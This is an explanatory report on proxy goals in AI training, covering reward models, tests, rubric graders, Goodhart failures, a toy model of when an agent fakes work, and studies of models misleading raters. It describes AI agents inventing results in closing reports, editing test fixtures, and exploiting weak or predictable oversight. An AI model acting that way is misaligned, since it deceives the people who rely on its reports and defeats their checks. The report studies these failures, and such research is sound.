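# Proxy goals in AI systems: rater approval, passing tests and reported success under strong and weak oversight

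## Background: how models are scored, and what a proxy goal is

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot measure directly. Developers cannot directly measure the quality of a piece of work, so they train and test AI systems on proxies such as a human judge's rating, the number of automated tests that pass, or a report that the task is complete. A system trained this way may learn to do good work. It may also learn to pursue the rating, the test result or the report itself. As long as good work is the surest way to get these, it is hard to tell from outside which the system has learned.

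Suppose an engineer asks two AI agents, programs built on a language model that can edit files, run commands and carry a task through many steps, to "make this search page faster and tell me when it is done". One agent aims to make the page faster, and the other aims to get the request marked as done. The engineer reads every changed line, times the page before and after, and runs a few dozen searches to check that they still return the right products. Under this review, both agents find the slow database query, fix it and report the new loading time accurately, because she would catch a fake and reopen the request. Even after months of working with both, she would have no reason to prefer either unless she began checking less closely, for instance by closing requests based on the agent's message alone.

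### How a score shapes a model

Much of the scoring happens before the model reaches users, during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a thermostat that starts with no rule for when to heat. It switches the heater on and off at random, collects more reward when it happens to heat a cold room or stop in a warm one, and settles into that pattern over many rounds of adjustment. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole response, which usually gets a single score. The adjustment makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the model can already write before this stage begins, trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting point. An agent's response may run to hundreds of steps, but the standard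 practice is still to give one reward at the end. The adjustment strengthens whatever led to the score, so the trainer's reasons for giving it affect the model only as far as the score reflects them.

Three sources of that number matter here, and human ratings are the oldest of them in this line of work. People can't rate every response in a long training run, so developers collect a smaller set of judgments and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, built with DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The program finds the reward function that best explains the picks, and reinforcement learning then optimises that function. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid the danger of "using a simple proxy for a complex goal". The learned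 reward function is a better proxy, but still a proxy, and OpenAI acknowledged that results are only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

For text, the usual reward model gives each response a score, r, and rests on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices. The probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

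If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score has no meaning as an absolute grade. The reward model estimates which response the judges would pick, which may not be the one that would serve the user better. Lambert writes that reward models "act as proxy objectives" for the training that follows.

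In automated testing, a program scores the model instead of a judge. It runs the model's code, or compares its answer with a known solution, and gives a reward if the result matches. A test suite for the search page might run two hundred stored queries, compare the results with a saved list of products, and fail any query that takes longer than 300 milliseconds. Developers often treat such rewards as robust because they don't depend on anyone's taste. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, object that these rewards are narrow because they depend only on an outcome that a program can check, and not on how the model arrived at it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that even with a reliable test of correctness, the trainer must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

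Plenty of work has no answer key, and there developers turn to graders, people or other models, who read what the agent has written. A model used as a grader typically works from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that search for evidence and write research reports, computes the main part of the reward as the weighted share of criteria that the report satisfies:

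reward = (sum of weight × score on each criterion) / (sum of weights).

A research agent's product is its report, so the grader is looking at the work itself. In the search page example, the product is a web page, and the agent's closing message is only an account of it. Suppose a rubric for that message has three criteria: it states a loading time lower than before (weight 3), explains what changed (weight 2), and gives the test results (weight 1). An agent that tried, failed and wrote an honest, thorough message would score 3 out of 6. An agent that failed and made up a loading time would score 6 out of 6, unless the grader could also time the page. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes the drawback of rubrics as a strong dependence on the grader's quality. When the grader is scoring an account of work, that quality includes access to something other than the account.

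In practice developers mix these sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaces the conventional reward model with a model that grades attempts guided by rubrics. The same network produces and grades the attempts, and DeepSeek trains it in both roles together. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a router that sends each attempt by an agent to rule-based checks, rubric grading or a combination. Both kinds of verdict are converted into a 0 or 1. It is harder to say how far the best-known commercial models follow the same recipes because, as Lambert notes, their developers have not released full training details.

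### Proxies, helpfulness and oversight

All of these scores are proxies, as defined at the start. Wang and colleagues formalize the idea with two functions. The first, r*, gives a response's true value to the people who want the work, and no one can observe it. The second, r̃, is the reward the trainer can compute. Problems arise when r̃ ranks responses differently from r*, so that a worse response scores above a better one. A proxy can therefore be harmless even if every score it gives is wrong, as long as it ranks responses correctly. The rubric for the closing message gets the ranking wrong because it scores the invented loading time above the honest admission.

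Lambert distinguishes over-optimising a proxy from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. A model that has over-optimised a proxy has become better at earning the score, even on new examples, but the score no longer reflects what users wanted. More data of the same kind fixes overfitting but may do nothing for over-optimisation.

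Helpfulness here means doing what the user wants, including saying plainly when the work did not get done. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a prompt as a lossy projection of the user's intent, because she leaves out much of what she requires when she takes it for granted. For example, the engineer did not write that the page must still show every matching product. An agent that speeds up the page by returning only the first ten does what she typed but not what she wanted. The request is therefore itself a proxy, one that arises in ordinary use rather than in training. If the delay comes from a supplier's server that the agent cannot change, the helpful response is to say so and leave the request open.

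A check is a single procedure for judging a piece of work, such as running a test suite or having a human rater or a model grade it. Oversight is all the checks on a system, in training and in use, plus the consequences of their results. The definition includes consequences because a check that catches faked work but changes nothing gives an agent no reason to avoid faking. In the example, the engineer oversees the work by reading the code, timing the page, trying the searches, and sending back whatever fails.

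### A trainer's proxy and a model's proxy goal

The proxies described so far are part of how people train or supervise a model. Anyone can confirm that a developer rewards passing tests, for example, by reading the training code. A proxy goal is instead a disposition in the model to choose actions because they are expected to score well on a proxy, whether or not they do the task well.

A model trained on test results does not necessarily want test results. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), a theoretical paper, uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals consistent with the rewards that the agent received in training. This set can contain many goals. If the engineer's full review had served as the reward, both "make the page faster" and "get the request marked as done" would belong to the set, because each leads to the same actions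 and so to the same rewards. We cannot tell from the rewards alone which of these goals the model has learned, or whether it has learned something messier than either.

Knowing a proxy is also different from pursuing it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, describe a capability with three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the check will accept it, and finding ways to raise the score without improving the solution. They call this capability dual-use. A model that has it can write code that both works and passes the check, or code that only passes, so having the capability doesn't prove that the model is pursuing the proxy.

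Reward hacking means earning reward or a passing score without doing the intended task. Beigi and colleagues score each program twice, on the incomplete tests used as the reward and on a complete set that the training does not use. They count the program as a hack when the first score is above one threshold and the second is below another. Wang and colleagues use the term for a drift during training towards responses that raise the proxy and lower the true value. Both definitions depend on results, not motive. An agent that returns ten products instead of all of them may have misread the request, may be repeating a trick that earned reward in training, or may want the request closed. Each would count as a hack if the check let it through. Conversely, an agent that wants only the closed request never hacks anything when the engineer reviews its work in full.

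This report uses "goal" to mean a pattern that predicts an agent's choices across situations. Saying that an agent "wants" or "aims at" something therefore implies nothing about consciousness or feeling, and does not require explicit deliberation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, does not require it either for one of the motivations he describes in his essay *Fitness-Seekers*. Most of the reasoning can be stored in advance, and the system need only "behave as though it wants" the thing. His broader term, "fitness-seeker", covers systems that aim at whatever gets their behaviour selected, such as reward or being deployed. He excludes rote patterns, such as writing the expected answer to a faulty test straight into the code, and classes them as reward hacking.

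A rote habit and a proxy goal predict different behavior when the check changes. Suppose the search-page agent stores ready-made answers to the two hundred test queries, and then the test suite is replaced by a person who reads its closing messages. If storing answers is a habit, the agent might keep doing it even though the answers are now useless, or there may be no particular behavior to expect. If the agent has a proxy goal, it would shift its effort to the message, and then to loading times if those were measured and rewarded instead. A single incident, however blatant, can't distinguish the two explanations, so the same system has to be observed under different kinds of checks.

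By this standard, Lambert's thermostat also has a goal in a thin sense, but a one-line rule about heating a cold room already predicts everything it does, so talk of a goal adds nothing. Predicting an agent that can write code, edit tests and compose reports would take a long list of such rules, and saying the agent has a goal is useful only if that predicts new cases better than the list does. An agent's goals may also be mixed. Mallen does not expect real systems to have clear-cut versions of the motivations he describes, and an agent might care about the page in most of its work and about the closed request when the work gets hard.

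Researchers suspected this problem well before such agents were in common use. Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that systems would get better at what people can measure, at the expense of what they care about. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that ordinary training on human feedback would by default teach capable models to aim for high scores. More recently, Ryan Greenblatt has used the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a general tendency to appear to have performed well at the expense of other aims. Whether they are right depends on what agents do when the engineer's review gets weaker because her checks miss more, cover less of the work, or can be influenced by the agent. If the work then gets worse while the reports stay good, researchers still have to find out whether the cause is a goal or only habit and error, and whether companies that want satisfied customers will remove the problem in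 the normal course of improving their products.

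## When a proxy goal and helpfulness lead to the same behaviour

The engineer could not tell her two agents apart because, under her full review, fixing the page was the best option even for the agent whose goal was to get the request closed. A proxy goal and helpfulness lead to the same behaviour when the action that best serves the proxy is the one a helpful agent would take. Whether they do depends on the tasks and the level of oversight as well as the goal, so a proxy goal isn't harmless or harmful by itself. The agent whose goal is to get requests closed may match the helpful agent on easy requests but behave differently on hard ones. Once the engineer starts closing easy requests without reading them, it may behave differently on those too.

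### A small model of faking

A small model, which is this report's own illustration and uses made-up numbers, shows where agreement ends. An agent cares only about passing a check. It can do the work honestly and report the result truthfully, or it can fake the work, for instance by inventing a loading time. Honest work passes with probability q. The check catches a fake with probability d, the detection probability. A pass is worth 1 to the agent, an honest failure is worth 0, and a caught fake costs it L. The two options are then worth:

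honest work = q

fake = (1 − d) − dL = 1 − d(1 + L)

Faking pays when the second is larger than the first, which means when

d < (1 − q) / (1 + L).

The numerator is the chance that honest work fails, which is the most that faking could add to the agent's chance of passing. The denominator is what the agent loses if it is caught, which is the pass it would otherwise have had plus the penalty. A helpful agent always works honestly, so the proxy-seeker behaves the same way whenever d is above this boundary.

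Suppose the check catches 30% of fakes and there is no penalty (d = 0.3, L = 0). Faking then has an expected reward of 0.7. The agent therefore works honestly and looks helpful on an easy task, where honest work passes 95% of the time, but it fakes a hard task, where honest work passes 20% of the time. Making it honest on the hard task requires a detection probability above 0.8, or above 0.2 if the penalty for a caught fake is 3.

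The engineer could also give partial credit, p, for an honest admission of failure. Honest work is then worth q + (1 − q)p, and the boundary falls to

(1 − q)(1 − p) / (1 + L).

The table gives the detection probability that the engineer must exceed for honesty to be the better choice.

| Situation | No penalty, no credit | Penalty L = 3 | Credit p = 0.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task (q = 0.95) | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
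| Hard task (q = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Attempt has already failed (q = 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The last row covers an agent that can see how its attempt went before it writes its report. Even an easy task fails 5% of the time, and an honest report of a failure can't pass. Without a penalty or partial credit, faking is then the better choice if the check ever misses a fake. If effort doesn't count against the agent, its best plan is to try first and fake only when the attempt fails. On the hard task at d = 0.3, this plan is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, slightly more than faking from the start. So an agent with a proxy goal might do a lot of real work and be dishonest mainly in its reports of failed attempts. The experiments described later examine whether actual models respond to detection and partial credit in this way.

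Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a similar model in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a rational offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. To calculate their "deterrence margin", they multiply the probability of an audit by the gap between the rewards for a good and a bad verdict, then subtract the gain from misbehaving. In the notation above, that is d(1 + L) − (1 − q). On the hard task at d = 0.3, the margin is −0.5 without a penalty and +0.4 with a penalty of 3.

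Their model also has an auditor with its own rewards, which changes the effect of penalties. The auditor loses some reward by auditing and gains reward only when it finds misconduct, so it has little reason to audit well-behaved agents. At the point where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, a heavier penalty lowers the rate of auditing but doesn't change the rate of honesty, which depends only on the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues add that training need not settle at this point, but the engineer could easily fall into the same pattern. If she sets a penalty of 3, finds no fakes for months and lets her detection probability slip from 0.3 to 0.15, a fake on the hard task is worth 0.4, while honest work is worth 0.2.

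### Three ways oversight weakens

The detection probability is the share of work that someone inspects multiplied by the chance that an inspection catches a fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same calculation for audits of companies that handle personal data. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time, catches a given deficiency with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Over three yearly audits, this rises to 0.686. Repeated checks also help the engineer if a fake stays in the code, where she might find it later, but not if it is in a closing message that she reads only once.

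When checking takes more effort, the engineer inspects a smaller share of the agent's changes. If the changes grow so long that she can read only one in ten instead of four in ten, her detection probability drops from 0.32 to 0.08, even though she reads as well as before. These figures assume that the agent can't predict which changes she will read. In that case, a detection probability of 0.32 is enough to deter faking on every change in the hard task with a penalty of 3. If the agent knows which 40% she reads, it works honestly on those and fakes the other 60%, where the detection probability is zero.

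Weaker checks lower the catch rate instead. She might still open the page to see that it works but stop timing it. On a hard-to-check task, where even a careful expert cannot easily tell good work from work that looks good, the catch rate is low however hard she tries. More inspection doesn't compensate, because the detection probability can never exceed the catch rate. If she reads everything with a 10% catch rate, the detection probability is 10%.

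A check is gameable if the agent can change its result without improving the work. Suppose the agent can edit the saved list of products that the test suite uses for comparison, and this cuts the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.1. With 40% of the work inspected, d, the chance of catching a fake, falls from 0.32 to 0.04. The engineer's estimate may stay at 0.32, since she measured it on fakes that didn't involve editing the list. The catch rate now depends partly on what the agent does, and a more capable agent may find ways to lower it that a weaker one would miss. Protecting the list, or making tampering easy to spot, helps more than running the tests more often.

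*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen language models, applies a similar division to the checks used to train coding agents, based on whether a check can run at scale, how much of the user's intent it covers, and how hard it is for a model to exploit. According to the paper, most existing checks meet two of these three criteria. Automated tests run easily at scale and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a little of the user's intent. Models used as judges also run easily at scale and cover more, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert reviewers cover intent well and are hard to exploit, but there aren't enough of them.

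Stricter tests don't fix thin coverage, because a bad test can also reject good work. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of tests that require a typographical error as the expected output. Suppose that, in the small model, a stricter test raises d, the chance of catching a fake, from 0.3 to 0.5, but lowers q, the chance that honest work passes, from 0.6 to 0.4. Without a penalty, the value of faking falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the value of honest work falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Faking is still worth 0.1 more, so the agent has as much reason to fake as before.

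### Failures with and without a faker

Proxies also fail when nobody fakes anything. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest measured value also picks a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose the search-page agent tries a hundred versions and keeps the one with the best measured time. If real differences and timing errors vary equally, a version that measures 100 milliseconds better than average is about 50 milliseconds better. It is still an improvement, and the engineer can correct for the overestimate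 if she knows how noisy her measurements are.

Extremal failure occurs when strong selection reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than they were built for. Similarly, among ordinary product search pages, faster ones are better for users, but the fastest page may be one that returns no products.

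In causal failure, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something related to it, and breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by changing them, without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to language models, in which a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

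Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named for a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The regulator's incentive adds its measure to the agent's goals, and the agent finds a way to affect the measure that the regulator had overlooked. In the small model, which describes this case, the agent aims to pass because passing is what counts, and faking is the way to pass that the regulator overlooked.

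The other three mechanisms can mislead an agent that sincerely wants a faster page but trusts its timing measurements too much, and they need different remedies. A heavier penalty for detected faking may deter an agent that deliberately games the measure, but it doesn't make noisy timings more reliable.

### Effort moves to what the check measures

An agent can also neglect part of a task without faking anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this in employment. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which no test measured.

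In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks at a personal cost, and the employer pays a wage that rises with measured output. The worker puts effort into each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. Suppose the employer can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

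B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate falls. With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and a ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ of 0.5, the best rate is zero, so the employer should pay nothing for test scores even though they have some value. If the tasks support each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 2.

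This helps to explain why a limited check sometimes works well. If the agent has to understand the code to make the search page faster, and that understanding also helps it keep the results correct, then rewarding speed improves both. But if the agent has a limited number of steps and uses them all on speed, the results get worse, and there is no false claim for the engineer to catch. The detection probability in the small model can't be used to estimate this kind of loss.

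Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a flat wage can be best when an unmeasured part of the job is essential. In their example, a home-remodelling contractor's punctuality is easy to measure but attention to detail is not, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all effort away from detail. The result relies on workers who will do a certain amount of good work without a bonus. An agent whose only goal is the score would do nothing useful if the score were removed. A model with mixed goals might behave more like the contractor.

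*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI agents and reaches a much stronger conclusion. It argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation, and that the share of dimensions the evaluation covers falls towards zero as agents get more tools. The second claim assumes that the relevant dimensions of quality grow with the number of possible tool combinations, while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because many combinations make no difference to the user and one broad check, such as trying the finished page, can cover many dimensions.

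### What it would take for a proxy never to mislead

Agreement asks only that the best action be the same. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for much more: a proxy such that no improvement in the score can ever make things worse. They compare policies, which are complete rules for what to do in every situation. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for the total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

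J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such reversal, the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed.

Their cleaning robot example shows how easily a proxy can reverse the owner's ranking. The owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for the attic alone and 0 for the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values at 2.

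The main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy together with every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. Any two reward functions that are unhackable on such a set rank all its policies in the same order, unless at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem therefore allows a proxy that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, although the abstract reads as if one of the two rewards had to be constant.

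The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two functions have the same direction, some small change in the frequencies increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other, and an open set of policies allows that change. This remains true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, because the set of those policies also contains an open subset.

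If the set of policies is finite, every true reward has some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. The corrected theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so a developer's test suite may not be one.

Two rewards can form a hackable pair and still lead to the same behaviour. Take the hard task with d = 0.9 and no penalty, and add the option of declining immediately and saying so. Under the check, an honest attempt is worth 0.2, a fake 0.1 and declining 0. The user would rank the honest attempt first, declining second and the fake last. The pair is hackable because the two rankings differ on the lower two options, but both put the honest attempt first, so an agent seeking the proxy makes the honest attempt. If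 the delay then turns out to come from a supplier's server and an honest attempt has no chance of success, the agent chooses the fake, although the user would prefer it to decline.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. The reversal may be tiny, or training may never reach it. Whether there is a reversal also depends heavily on which policies are compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, compares only two policies, the best one under a repaired proxy and a reference policy, and proves that no reversal occurs between them.

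### Does it all depend on how one models the proxy?

A philosophical objection to this line of work is that each result assumes a particular kind of proxy, and a theorem about one kind need not hold for another. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) distinguishes three kinds. A proxy might leave out some features that matter, include them all but weigh them too simply, or track something else that tends to go along with the goal.

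Neth's main target is a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which resources are limited and the proxy leaves out some features. Maximising such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources left there could raise the proxy score if moved elsewhere. This can leave things better or worse overall, depending on the starting point. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising happiness gives a total value of about 4.25, which is a loss if both start at 3 (a total of 6) but a small gain if both start at 2 (a total of 4).

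Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached their stronger conclusion by assuming a technical condition. Neth objects that this condition rules out any limit on how bad things can get. He replaces it with a more modest condition, that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today and that every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Under that condition, maximising the proxy still eventually leaves things worse than they started. The result covers only the long run and leaves out strategic interaction.

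Other results also depend on their assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that pushing a proxy too far may be either useless for the goal or harmful to it, depending on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than an existing base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, so a policy can exploit its proxy in small ways without counting as hacking.

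The objection succeeds against sweeping claims that optimising any proxy must end badly. The theorems give good reason to expect the proxy and the goal to disagree somewhere, but they don't establish how large the disagreement is or whether an agent will find it. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a particular agent will fake a particular task when faking is to its advantage. We can assess that claim without a general theory of proxies, by estimating how often honest work passes, how often someone catches a fake, and what the consequences are. The small model is also open to the objection, since someone had to decide what counts as a fake and to treat every pass as equally valuable. But unlike a theorem about all proxies, it makes predictions that an experimenter can test by changing one number at a time.

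### What the small model leaves out

Effort is the simplest factor omitted so far. If honest work reduces the agent's payoff by c and faking takes no effort, the boundary without partial credit rises to (1 − q + c) / (1 + L). With c = 0.3, honesty on the easy task requires a detection probability of 0.35 instead of 0.05, so an agent that was honest at d = 0.3 now fakes. Effort also makes partial credit less useful, because an agent that can collect p by declining at once gains only q(1 − p) − c from a real attempt. With half credit on the hard task, that gain is 0.1 − c, so the agent may well decline honestly without having tried.

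The calculation also assumes that the agent chooses afresh each time, whereas a trained model may act from habit. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only in the sense that training makes the behaviour more likely. In that sense, the calculation describes what training strengthens. If fakes earn 0.7 on hard tasks and honest attempts earn 0.2, training will tend to strengthen faking, provided the model tries it. A model that never tries it may stay honest even under a check that would have rewarded faking. A habit formed under one check may also persist under another, so the boundary could predict behaviour well during training but badly in use.

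An agent with a proxy goal acts on its estimate of the detection probability, which may be wrong. On the hard task with a penalty of 3, the boundary between faking and honest work is 0.2. An agent that believes the probability is 0.5 will work honestly even if the engineer has stopped checking, and an agent that believes it is 0.1 will fake even if she catches nine fakes in ten. The first agent's good behaviour depends on its mistake, and may end when it learns that she has stopped checking.

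## Pleasing raters

A model that aims to please raters chooses the response it expects the rater to score highest. The rater may be a paid annotator comparing two answers, a user clicking thumbs-up, or another model acting as a judge. The model's target is the score this rater will actually give with the knowledge and time available.

Pleasing raters differs from seeking their considered approval, which they would give if they knew all the relevant facts and had time to think. A model that seeks considered approval would point out a flaw the rater had missed, because an informed rater would want to know about it. A model that aims only for a high score has no reason to mention the flaw unless candour raises the score. Pleasing raters also differs from politeness, which affects how an answer is phrased but not whether it is true. A polite answer can still state that an engineer's plan won't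 work.

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether an index, a sorted list that helps a database find entries quickly, would speed up the search page. The system could reply that it probably wouldn't, because the page looks for words in the middle of product names, where an ordinary index rarely helps, and suggest timing the query first. Or it could reply that an index will certainly cut the loading time to 100 milliseconds. The hedged answer is correct. An expert with an hour can try the index on a copy of the database, see no improvement and choose the hedged answer. A novice with a minute may well choose the other one because it offers a fix.

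Suppose, for illustration, that novices choose the wrong answer 73% of the time and experts choose the correct one 88% of the time. In the reward model described earlier, these rates give the wrong answer a one-point lead among novices and the correct answer a two-point lead among experts. If experts supply less than about 38% of the comparisons, most of the pooled choices favour the wrong answer, and a reward model that fits those choices will score it higher. A helpful model would still give everyone the correct answer, while a model whose goal is a high score would give it only to raters it took for experts.

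### The robot hand

In its 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, OpenAI tried to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The raters saw the scene from the camera's position and could not judge depth. OpenAI fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

The robot could learn this without any concept of a rater, because approval for a hand position that looked right was enough. The raters misjudged the work, and the reward model may have learned their preferences accurately. A reward model can also mispredict the raters' preferences, giving high scores to responses they would dislike.

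### Over-optimising a prediction of the raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured how much harm mistakes about raters' preferences can do. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

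They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged but generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different responses have moved from those of the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's gold score is zero, the gold score R follows

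best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In the best-of-n formula, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. It falls back to zero when d = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

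The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same distance as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

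The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak's location must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, so a developer with less data should stop sooner.

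In the 2022 experiment, the gold score fell because the language model had found responses that the simulated raters would have rejected. If the responses had fooled those raters, as the robot hand fooled its raters, the gold score would have risen.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at judging a model's work. The model either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, while ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the output came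 from the model before or after training.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a general reward model, based on preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site, and another against a task-specific one. For programming, they gave a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how the students checked programs. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 on average.

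| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points in the first. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

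Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training was far from standard, so these results are weaker evidence than they appeared that standard training teaches models to mislead people. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. The model in training was given only a short piece of the passage, which for about 86–88% of the questions didn't contain enough information to find the answer. When they reran the original setup, the model learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

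Chandna and colleagues re-ran the general reading setting with a newer model, gave both models the whole passage, and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but not all of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two settings. In the programming setting, they found that the training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

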